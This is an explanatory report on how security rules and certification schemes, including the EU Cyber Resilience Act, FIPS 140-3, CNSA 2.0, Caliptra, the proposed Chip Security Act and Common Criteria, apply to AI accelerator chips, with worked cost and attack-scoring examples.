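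Annex I covers products as different as toys and firewalls, so a draft standard gives a better idea of what it means for a chip. *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026), from the EU standards body CENELEC, has separate requirements for areas including secure start-up, updates, isolation, storage, cryptography, erasure of data and reporting of security events. An annex links these requirements to the CRA. The draft does not cover ASICs, but most of its headings are relevant to an accelerator.

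The example accelerator's secure boot and attestation match the headings on start-up and authenticating the chip, and its encrypted memory helps with secure storage. But the maker would also have to show that the chip has capabilities it doesn't advertise, such as erasing one customer's data before the next customer uses it and reporting security events.

If a requirement does not apply to a product, the maker must justify leaving it out. If a risk remains, the European Parliament and Council expect the maker to address it another way, such as by limiting the product's intended purpose to trusted environments or warning users. A maker could therefore exclude physical attacks, as Intel does, if it sells the chip only for guarded data centres and does not advertise protection from their operators.

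Products must enter the EU market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and this requirement could cost chip makers the most. US buyers lost their case over Intel's continued sale of processors it knew were flawed, but in the EU the CRA's requirements will apply to each new unit. If a laboratory breaks the example accelerator's root of trust and no firmware update can fix the flaw, the maker may have to stop placing that design on the EU market until it has new silicon, which could take a year or more. The maker could argue that the flaw is not "exploitable", because the CRA uses that term only for vulnerabilities that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. A major point of dispute is likely to be whether an attack that requires physical access to a server counts as practical.

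### Who has to check the chip

Besides assessing the risks, the maker must prepare technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. The class determines who carries out the conformity assessment. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* sets out the routes:

- For a default product, the maker can do the assessment itself.
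- For a Class I product, the maker can do it only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme at the "substantial" level. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment.
- For a Class II product, the maker always needs an outside assessment.

Critical products do not currently need a European certificate, although Mondaq also states that they do. The CRA lets the Commission make certification compulsory for a critical category through a delegated act (a rule it adopts under powers the CRA gives it), but it must first study the effect on the market. Until the Commission adopts such an act, an outside assessment is enough.

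A notified body, an organisation approved by a member state for the purpose, carries out the outside assessment. The timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page calls for enough notified bodies across the EU by 11 December 2026, but there may still be a queue. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records participants' concern that competition for notified bodies could intensify, partly because makers of default products may also want an outside assessment.

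The company that builds the chip into a server has its own duty to check components. It can look for the CE mark, review the chip's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities or run its own tests. The server builder can't learn much from the mark alone, because it looks the same whether a notified body or the maker assessed the chip.

### Presumption of conformity and the unfinished standards

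Under the presumption of conformity, authorities must presume that a product complies with the law if it meets a recognised standard or scheme, until somebody shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A published standard creates the presumption only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

No chip standard had reached that point by early December 2026. The forecasts in the table come from iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) and iTeh's pages for the two related drafts. The statuses come from Applus+ Laboratories' *CRA standards mapping*, last updated in late November.

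| Draft | Chips covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 50765 | Class I microprocessors and microcontrollers | Public comment finished, publication forecast for 10 February 2027 |
| prEN 50766 | Class II tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | Public comment finished, publication forecast for 10 February 2027 |
| prEN 50764 | Smartcard platforms and secure elements | Public comment finished, publication forecast for 10 February 2027 |
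| prEN 50767 | Class I ASICs and FPGAs | Still in development |

The first CRA standard came out on 18 November. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles, with more than 30 other standards on the way. In *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, IBF Solutions does not expect the Commission to list the standard's main part in the Official Journal, so following it would not create a presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions also reports that on 10 November the Commission extended the standards bodies' deadline for all product-specific standards by three months, from 30 October 2026 to the end of January 2027. The three most advanced chip drafts are already forecast to miss the new deadline.

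The maker of the example accelerator is worse off, because the standard for ASICs is furthest behind. The standard's scope may also fit AI chips badly. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 50767:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's page for the project, an ASIC's maker is likely to know the intended use of the finished device. That is true of a chip designed for one model of car radio, but the maker of the example accelerator knows that the chip will run AI models in a data centre without knowing whether those models will be used to write advertisements or to read X-rays.

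So the maker should plan on using a notified body. If it could persuade the authorities that the accelerator is a microprocessor, it might be able to assess the chip itself, provided prEN 50765 is finished and listed in time. However, the resulting presumption of conformity would be modest. NEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) gives the draft's scope as AVA_VAN level 1 or no AVA_VAN claim. A document of the same title from BSI, the British standards body, describes the original proposal as covering network and software attacks, with no claim of physical tamper-resistance. CENELEC's later draft has a heading on tamper-resistance, but a buyer worried about fault injection should still ask for more than conformity with the standard.

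A certificate under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, could also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission planned to adopt a delegated act in the fourth quarter of 2026 that would specify when an EUCC certificate counts as evidence of meeting the CRA. In June it was still refining the conditions, and members of its expert group were asking what would happen if a certificate were withdrawn. As of early December, there were no public reports that the Commission had adopted the act. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have a period in which they can object.

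An EUCC certificate may also cover too little. The CRA applies to the full product over its whole life, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation covers only the Target of Evaluation, which can be much smaller than the product. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation on smartcards and secure elements, warns that a maker cannot claim the presumption of conformity unless it closes such gaps. If the example accelerator's maker certified only the root of trust, the certificate would not cover the memory encryption or most of the firmware. It would have to widen the Security Target, the document that states what the evaluation covers, or show in another way that the rest complies.

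### What a breach can cost

Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* puts the maximum fine for serious violations, including a maker's failure to meet its obligations, at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher maximum once turnover passes €600 million. If the example accelerator is its maker's only product, turnover is 50,000 × $30,000, or $1.5 billion, and the maximum fine is $37.5 million.

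The maximum fine of $37.5 million is not much more than the $30 million a year the maker would save by leaving out the security features. If it left them out for three years and then paid the maximum fine, it would still be $52.5 million ahead. The actual fine could be lower, depending on the member state, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the maker did to correct it.

Losing access to the EU market is a bigger threat. Importers and distributors must withhold products that do not comply. If half of the example accelerators are sold in the EU, the maker would lose $750 million in sales a year. Large customers would probably also want to know why the chips were withheld.

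### Whether a maker can escape by aiming lower

A microprocessor is in Class II only if its maker designed it to resist tampering at AVA_VAN level 2 or 3. A maker could therefore aim for level 1, stay in Class I and perhaps avoid an outside assessment. The European Commission chose AVA_VAN levels because they are standardised and already widely used, which gives makers legal certainty. But under this rule, a better-protected chip can face a more burdensome procedure than a weaker one.

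How tempting this is depends on the chip's price. Suppose an outside assessment costs $1 million. Spread over 50,000 example accelerators, that is $20 each, or less than 0.1% of the price. For a $2 microcontroller that sells 5 million units, it is 20 cents each, or 10% of the price. Delay matters more for an expensive chip. A three-month wait for a notified body would postpone $187.5 million of EU sales of the example accelerator.

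For now, a maker gains little by moving a chip from Class II to Class I, because both classes need an outside assessment until a standard is listed. The incentive will grow once the Commission lists prEN 50765. The maker of the example accelerator won't have this incentive if the authorities accept that the chip is an ASIC, because ASICs have no AVA_VAN threshold to stay below.

The main legal limit on aiming for a lower class is that the maker must do the same risk assessment in every class. A lower class can change who checks the chip, but not the security that the risks require. If a chip's foreseeable uses call for protection against physical attack, a chip without it can breach Annex I even in the default class. This limit depends on enforcement, though. When a maker assesses its own chip, nobody independent has to look at the risk assessment before the chip goes on sale, and an authority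 may not ask for it until something has gone wrong.

The maker can also try to lower the assessed risk by restricting the chip's intended purpose to trusted environments. It can then no longer credibly sell the chip to customers who want protection from the operator. The restriction also does not remove the liability risk, because under the Product Liability Directive a warning does not make a defective product safe.

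Public and private buyers can demand stricter security than the CRA requires, although member states cannot add their own cybersecurity requirements for putting a covered product on the market. A cloud company could refuse to buy an accelerator designed for less than AVA_VAN level 3, whatever its class. Someone who buys a camera with a $2 microcontroller inside has no such bargaining power, so designing for a lower level is most likely to work for the cheapest AI chips.

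## Meeting the demands of the US government and large cloud buyers

The United States has no general law like the EU's CRA that sets security requirements for chips. Specific demands come mostly from large buyers instead. The US government sets them through purchasing rules for its own systems, and the biggest cloud companies set them through contracts and shared specifications.

A maker that refuses such terms loses only the sale. Suppose federal agencies with classified work would buy 1,000 of the example accelerators a year for $30 million, half of it gross profit. Refusing their terms would cost the maker $15 million a year, while refusing those of a cloud customer that buys 20,000 chips a year would cost it $300 million a year. The cloud company can therefore demand much more than the agencies, although it may just copy the government's published rules into its contracts.

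### CNSS Policy 11 and the NIAP product list

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets security policy for the US government's most sensitive computers, such as those that hold classified information or control weapons. Its Policy 11 governs which commercial security products agencies can buy for those systems. The policy also covers products that provide security functions but have another main purpose, arguably including accelerators with encrypted memory and attestation.

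The policy requires an evaluation against a Protection Profile approved by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. A commercial laboratory does the evaluation under Common Criteria, and NIAP checks the laboratory's work and adds the product to its Product Compliant List. Agencies normally can't buy an unlisted product for national security systems, but its maker can still sell it to other customers.

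NIAP has profiles for categories such as operating systems, mobile devices and network equipment, but none specifically for AI accelerators, so it has nothing to evaluate the example accelerator against. A server builder might use the profile for general-purpose computing platforms, but that evaluation would mostly test the server's own start-up and management functions. For now, Policy 11 probably affects AI chips mainly by separately requiring that a product's cryptography pass validation under FIPS 140-3.

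### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software inside a defined boundary that encrypts data, signs messages or handles keys. The standard applies to both ordinary federal agencies and national security systems when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. Agencies cannot waive it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards unvalidated encryption as no protection. A federal buyer would have to treat data in the example accelerator's encrypted memory as plain text until the maker had a certificate.

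Chip makers also face this demand through their customers. A cloud company that wants to host federal data needs authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, which requires validated cryptography. NVIDIA's *Appendix C* defines "Government ready" software as software that meets the applicable requirements for uses up to FedRAMP High, the strictest level.

To get a certificate, the maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module and send a report to a validation programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government. The laboratory pays a fee, NIST's reviewers send questions, and NIST issues the certificate once it has satisfactory answers. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 183 modules at this stage on 23 November, and its *IUT List* (2026) showed another 226 still with laboratories on 28 November.

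The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms that work correctly, but little physical protection. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as a seal or coating that shows damage if somebody opens the module. Level 3 requires stronger physical barriers and a response to some intrusions, and Level 4 adds protection against fault injection. The standard also has a chapter on side-channel attacks, but NIST adopted it without setting a pass mark for them. A Level 2 certificate is therefore almost no evidence that the example accelerator would resist such an attack.

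### Which AI chips hold a FIPS certificate

NVIDIA's H100 is the clearest case. An archived NIST list in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows the "H100 Tensor Core GPU" as under test from 22 February 2024. Corsec, the consultancy that NVIDIA hired for the process, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the chip has since passed FIPS 140 at Level 2, with certificate number 5446. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so NIST must have issued the H100's at about that time. The process took about 29 months, and NVIDIA now sells chips two generations newer.

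The module's name on NIST's list suggests that it is the whole GPU, but the name alone does not confirm this. Corsec's notice gives the level and certificate number but not the module's boundary. The security policy that NIST publishes with each certificate states the boundary, the approved algorithms and the exact hardware and firmware versions. A buyer can use it to check whether the module includes the engine that encrypts traffic between the GPU and the host, and whether the certificate covers the buyer's firmware version. Either way, NIST has validated only the H100's cryptography, not the isolation between customers or the rest of the firmware.

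NVIDIA has also submitted a module from Vera, the central processor that it sells alongside its newest GPUs. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) records that the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" reached NIST on 21 August and went into review on 16 September. PSC probably refers to the processor's security controller, which is much smaller than the processor itself. The module was still in review on 6 November, but NIST's list of 23 November shows no NVIDIA module. NIST may have issued the certificate by then, or the module may be one of nine entries that are not shown on the list. Vera's module waited less than four weeks for its review to start, so slow validation is not always due to the queue at NIST.

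For smaller AI chips, the module is usually an enclave rather than the neural processor. NXP's i.MX95, for example, includes a neural processor, but the laboratory is testing its EdgeLock Enclave, which holds the keys. Apple has submitted the key store in its own chips at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. AMD's Versal, a family of reconfigurable chips, some with AI engines, has been under test since August 2025. Neither NIST list names AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. These may still have validated cryptography, because the lists leave out modules that have completed validation, and ten entries across the two lists are hidden.

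### CNSA 2.0 and firmware signing

A large quantum computer could break the signature methods that most chips now use to check their firmware. In 2022 the NSA published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a list of algorithms that should withstand such a machine, for use in national security systems. It specifies AES-256 for encryption, SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for general signatures. It also allows two older hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware.

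Under the NSA's timetable, new purchases for national security systems must comply with the new algorithm suite from 1 January 2027 unless the agency says otherwise. For firmware signing, makers were supposed to support and prefer the new algorithms by 2025, and systems must use them exclusively by 2030. Equipment that can't support the suite is due to leave service by the end of 2030.

Firmware comes early in the schedule because the first signature check is hard to change. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, part of the documentation for a Linux graphics driver, explains that the root of trust in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from read-only memory inside the GPU, before any other firmware can run. The factory fixes the contents of that memory when it makes the chip. If the code there can verify only an older type of signature, a later update can add better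 checks to later stages of startup, but an attacker who can forge the older signature can load malicious code before those checks run.

LMS suits firmware signing because the chip needs little more than a hash function to verify a signature. The maker starts with a set of secret random numbers and hashes each one repeatedly to form a chain. The ends of the chains make up a one-time public key. A signature reveals one point on each chain, and the message determines which points. The chip hashes onward from those points and checks that it reaches the right ends. A tree of hashes combines many one-time keys into a single public key. A tree of height 15 covers 2¹⁵ (32,768) signatures, which is plenty for one chip's firmware.

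The risk is that the maker's signing system uses the same one-time key for two different messages. This reveals two points on many of the chains, and an attacker may be able to combine them to forge a third signature. NIST therefore requires makers to generate these keys and sign with them inside a hardware module that never exports them. The signatures are also bigger. An LMS signature in a common configuration takes 1,620 bytes and an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve method that many chips use today.

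The cost of complying depends mostly on when the maker decides to comply. Suppose adding LMS to the example accelerator costs $1 million before the design is final, but $20 million afterwards because the maker needs new silicon. At $15 million a year of gross profit from the agencies, the maker would recover the cost of the early change in less than a month, but the late change would take 16 months. With the late change, the maker may also lose sales while it waits for the new chips.

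No laboratory issues a CNSA 2.0 certificate. NIST's validation programmes test whether a product computes the algorithms correctly, NIAP includes those algorithms in its profiles, and the purchasing agency has to check the rest. FIPS also approves weaker options that CNSA 2.0 excludes, such as AES with 128-bit keys, so a FIPS certificate like the H100's doesn't show that a chip meets CNSA 2.0.

### S.A.F.E. and shared firmware reviews

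Cloud companies worry about firmware security because each of their servers contains firmware from dozens of suppliers. Each company used to audit that firmware separately or rely on the supplier's assurances. In 2023, the Open Compute Project (OCP), through which cloud companies and their suppliers share hardware designs, started a common review process called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement, or S.A.F.E. Microsoft and Google helped create it, and the first approved review firms were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group.

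The maker chooses an approved firm, pays it, and gives it access to the source code and design documents. The firm looks for vulnerabilities, and the maker can fix them before the review ends. The maker keeps the detailed findings private but can share them with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The firm also signs a short report for publication, which lists the product, the firmware version, a hash of the reviewed firmware, and the remaining issues with a severity score for each.

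The hash makes the report more useful than an ordinary audit summary. When the example accelerator attests to the firmware it is running, a cloud company's software can compare the attested hash with the one in the report. If they differ, the review doesn't apply to that chip, so a report on last year's firmware doesn't cover this year's.

S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. A maker with three serious unfixed flaws can still publish a report, and each buyer decides whether to accept it. The consequences of refusing a review also depend on the buyer, since OCP can't force a maker to have one. The process should save money for makers with several large customers. If each of the example accelerator's two cloud customers wanted its own $200,000 audit, a shared review would halve the bill. But the maker selects and pays its reviewer, and a firmware review does little to show whether the circuits resist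 fault injection.

Each report applies to one firmware version rather than a whole product line, so it is hard to generalize about which AI chips are covered. A buyer has to look up the exact version in OCP's public repository. An AI server also contains network cards, storage drives and management controllers, and a report on one of these does not cover the accelerator in the same server.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

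Cloud buyers went further by helping to design Caliptra, a root of trust that a maker can build into a processor, GPU or other data-centre chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began the project through the Open Compute Project in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts it. Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design, start-up code and firmware.

Caliptra starts before the chip's other firmware and holds a secret unique to the chip. It hashes each piece of firmware before the chip runs it and combines the hash with the secret to derive new keys. If an intruder changes the firmware, the derived keys change, so the altered chip can't pass as the original. Caliptra also uses the hashes for attestation. Version 1 could verify LMS signatures on its own firmware, and version 2 added circuits for ML-DSA, which helps chipmakers meet CNSA 2.0.

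Caliptra's open design removes some of the secrecy that made the H100 hard for Gu and colleagues to analyse. But buyers cannot tell from the design whether a particular chip contains the published circuits, or whether the maker connected them properly. The maker still supplies the fuses, the clock and the source of random numbers, and a mistake in any of them could undermine Caliptra. No outside body has to approve the finished implementation, so a buyer that wants assurance must require a test or review in its contract.

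A founder's chips may not contain Caliptra. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, such as the H100 and B200, use the company's own Foundation Security Processor as their root of trust. For any other accelerator, a buyer should ask the maker which version of Caliptra the chip contains, if any. The maker of the example accelerator could use Caliptra instead of the $50 root-of-trust chiplet it buys from a supplier. This would save the purchase price, but the maker would have no supplier to share the cost if the root of trust failed.

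### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would use law rather than purchasing power to require that exported AI chips have some way to verify their location. It is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that smugglers often use a shell company to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on.

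The bill's text has changed several times. The first House version, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate". Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) then listed acceptable methods, including a check in which a trusted server measures how quickly the chip replies. In some cases, a US company could instead certify that it kept continuous, secure control of the chips.

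The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of its requirements conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a release from the House committee on China, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls the bill light regulation that does not require location tracking or remote shut-off. It also says the bill accepts companies' existing security practices and lets the Commerce Department waive some rules.

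Pressure to pass the bill grew in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links this partly to allegations that Megaspeed, a large NVIDIA customer in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China. The Senate put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, but the administration did not endorse it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not released or passed that package by 4 December, so the Act was not yet law. Eastland says the current version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI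 chips sent abroad.

The timing method relies on a physical limit. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with its attestation key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server. A chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China.

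Supporters argue that verification is cheap and uses features the chips already have. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites working prototypes on NVIDIA chips and argues that verification would let the government approve more exports instead of imposing broad bans. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill only requires chipmakers to have a reliable way to confirm that chips reach the intended customer.

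NVIDIA's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Action Fund replies that the bill's text rules out interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. That addresses the complaint about kill switches but not the broader security objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location features could create new ways to break into the systems that use the chips. A feature that only signs a challenge would give an intruder little more to attack, but one that accepts commands over the network would add a lot.

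NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That argument became much weaker on 30 November, when NVIDIA said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes a program on the server that collects data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can support this data with cryptographic attestation, but the older Hopper chips, including the H100, cannot do so within the tool. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement.

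A smuggler can leave the software off, although a chip that stops responding is a reason to investigate. Forged responses would be harder to detect. An attacker who had extracted a chip's attestation key, as researchers have done with AMD and Intel server processors, could use a small computer in Malaysia to answer the challenges while the accelerator ran in Shenzhen. A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without moving them. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November.

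### Naming a measure or asking for an evaluation

CNSA 2.0 and the Chip Security Act specify what a chip must have, while Policy 11 and S.A.F.E. call for an outside party to examine it. FIPS 140-3 does some of both by limiting the choice of algorithms and having a laboratory test them.

When a requirement names a specific measure, a chip maker knows in advance what to build. The maker of the example accelerator could have read in 2022 which signatures its read-only memory would need in 2027, and a buyer can quickly check whether the chip supports them. The result of an evaluation comes late, after 29 months in the H100's case. Products in a category without a profile, such as AI accelerators under NIAP, may get no result at all.

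A chip can include a security measure that a rule requires and still be vulnerable. Before researchers bypassed memory error correction with a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA card, requiring it as a defense would have seemed sensible. Evaluators can try the newest attacks and examine how the parts work together, at least within the boundary the maker has chosen. Requiring a specific measure is better than relying on evaluation when experts agree on the solution and silicon is slow to change, as with firmware signatures. It is a poor way to ensure resistance to fault injection, because a sensor that triggers at the wrong voltage would still satisfy a rule requiring a sensor.

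The Chip Security Act calls for location verification but leaves the method to the Commerce Department, so its effect on hardware could be small. If the department accepts inventory records or software like Fleet Intelligence, chipmakers may not have to change their chips. If it also required an independent test of whether someone could forge a chip's location, chipmakers would have to protect the attestation key against an attacker who owns the chip, which would give them a much stronger reason to improve the hardware.

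## Taking a chip through a Common Criteria evaluation

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the maker states what its product protects and against whom, an independent laboratory checks those claims, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The maker chooses how much of the chip to include and how strong an attacker to consider, so two certified chips may have gone through very different evaluations.

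The standard comes with a manual, the Common Evaluation Methodology (ISO/IEC 18045), which lists the checks an evaluator must make. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard's part on assurance levels in April, but the laboratory Combitech still uses the 2022 edition for its 2026 projects, according to its *Current certifications*.

### Who takes part and who pays

The maker normally chooses and pays the laboratory, and may also pay a consultant to write the documents that the laboratory will read. A strict laboratory risks losing customers to a lenient one. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) suggests that this pressure matters most in the search for vulnerabilities, because nobody can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw and the laboratory has to decide how hard to look.

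The certification body's review is meant to limit that danger. In the United States, NIAP does the review. For EUCC, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bars makers from assessing their own products and requires the laboratory and the certification body to operate independently of each other. A national authority supervises both.

### Drawing the boundary

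The maker first decides which parts of the product belong to the Target of Evaluation. For the example accelerator, the target could be only the root of trust, or it could also include the memory encryption, the attestation firmware and the circuits that separate customers' data.

The laboratory assumes that everything outside the boundary works as the maker describes. The maker can also replace a security function with an assumption. For example, if the Security Target includes the assumption that only trustworthy staff can reach the server, the laboratory does not have to try attacks that a dishonest employee of the cloud company could make.

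Under EUCC, the certificate or the report published with it must make clear whether the evaluation covered the whole product or only parts of it.

### Writing the Security Target

The Security Target sets out the threats, the assumptions and two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements describe what the product must do. Assurance requirements describe what the maker must hand over and how thoroughly the laboratory must examine it.

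Suppose the threat to the example accelerator is an intruder who loads altered firmware. The maker's objective is for the chip to run only firmware the maker has signed. A functional requirement would name the signature algorithm and state that the chip must check the signature before starting the firmware. Under an assurance requirement, the laboratory might get access to the circuit design and attack the signature check with a specified level of effort.

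A maker can write these requirements itself or take them from a Protection Profile for its type of product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) updated the EU's list of recommended profiles, which includes one for security chips and one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, but none for AI accelerators. Under EUCC, the maker of the example accelerator can still write its own Security Target for the whole chip.

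The US scheme removes this choice. NIAP requires exact conformance, which means the Security Target must contain every requirement in an approved profile and no others. Two firewalls on NIAP's list are therefore easy to compare, because they have passed the same tests. But a maker can't use the evaluation to show that its product resists a stronger attacker than the profile specifies. Patel explains that evaluations against these profiles normally consider an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public information, who is much weaker than the attackers likely to target an AI company's model.

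### The assurance levels

Outside the US scheme, makers usually choose one of seven ready-made sets of assurance requirements, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The table summarises how Common Criteria (2022) defines them.

| Level | Main addition to the level below | AVA_VAN level | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Interfaces, user instructions and a search for published flaws | 1 | Basic |
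| EAL2 | Basic design and the maker's own test results | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests and security at the development site | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design, with source code or circuit design | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design description in a structured, semi-formal notation | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Mathematical model of selected security policies | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Mathematical design description, with the laboratory confirming all the maker's tests | 5 | High |

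The EAL measures how closely the laboratory looked, not how much the chip protects. An EAL6 certificate for a random number generator would not cover memory encryption. A maker that wants a level above EAL4 should decide before it designs the chip, because the Common Criteria text describes EAL4 as the highest level that a maker is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line.

Makers can add requirements to an EAL or replace some with stricter ones, which the standard calls augmentation. Rambus, for example, has a certificate from TÜV Rheinland (2022) for a set of AES encryption circuits at "EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5". The certificate also includes stricter requirements for the development site and for testing. The augmentation raised the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) from level 3, the usual level for EAL4, to level 5, which EAL6 and EAL7 use, but did not require the semi-formal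 design documents that begin at EAL5.

This combination suits chips because EAL4 is the lowest level at which evaluators see the source code or circuit design, which they need to imitate a skilled attacker. The maker can also spend its money on attack testing instead of formal descriptions. But the certificate applies only to one version of the encryption circuits. If the maker of the example accelerator built them into its chip, it could not call the whole chip certified.

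### Evidence and laboratory testing

The maker must then produce evidence, which for an EAL4 evaluation of the example accelerator would include a description of every security interface, the detailed design, the relevant circuit design and firmware code, and the maker's own test results. The maker must also show how it tracks versions, protects its development site and delivers chips safely to customers.

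The laboratory checks these documents against each other and against the chip. Its evaluators follow the maker's instructions to put the chip into the certified configuration, repeat some of the maker's tests and add their own. Much of the testing involves deliberately provoking failures. An evaluator might give the chip firmware with an invalid signature and check both that the chip refuses it and that the invalid signature is the reason.

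In vulnerability analysis, the evaluators search published research and, from EAL2 upwards, the maker's documents for weaknesses in the chip, then try to exploit them. If an attack works, they have to estimate how difficult it would be for someone outside the laboratory.

### Scoring an attack

For smartcards and similar chips, European evaluators use the points system in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Version 2 has applied to new EUCC certifications since December 2025.

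ENISA divides an attack into two phases. Identification covers developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation covers repeating it on another chip, assuming that a different attacker has step-by-step instructions from the first. Evaluators score each phase and add the points.

Suppose the laboratory finds a physical attack that extracts an accelerator's unique key. An expert needs more than a month to develop the attack, using documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. A less skilled person can then repeat it in less than a day. Development and repetition each require fewer than ten chips and equipment costing between €10,000 and €200,000, which ENISA normally classes as specialised.

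| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Access to chips | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | Not required | 0 | Not applicable | – |
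| **Total** | | **15** | | **9** |

attack potential = 15 + 9 = 24 points

The evaluators compare this total with a set of bands. The easiest successful attack matters most, because an attacker would choose that one.

| Points | The chip resists attackers with this potential | AVA_VAN level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 1 or 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
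| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

If this is the easiest attack, the example accelerator can meet AVA_VAN level 3 but not level 4. To reach level 5, the maker needs seven more points. It could gain four by changing the design so that both phases of the attack require bespoke equipment costing more than €200,000, and three by making the attack take between a week and a month to repeat.

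The result also depends on each chip having its own key. If every unit of the example accelerator contained the same secret, the first successful attack would expose them all. ENISA normally gives no exploitation points in that case, so the total would fall from 24 to 15 and the chip would get no rating.

The total is less exact than it looks. If the expert had used ten chips instead of nine during identification, the score would have been 25 and the chip would have met level 4. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out, and they rarely spend more than three months attacking a product. The maker can challenge the laboratory's figures, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

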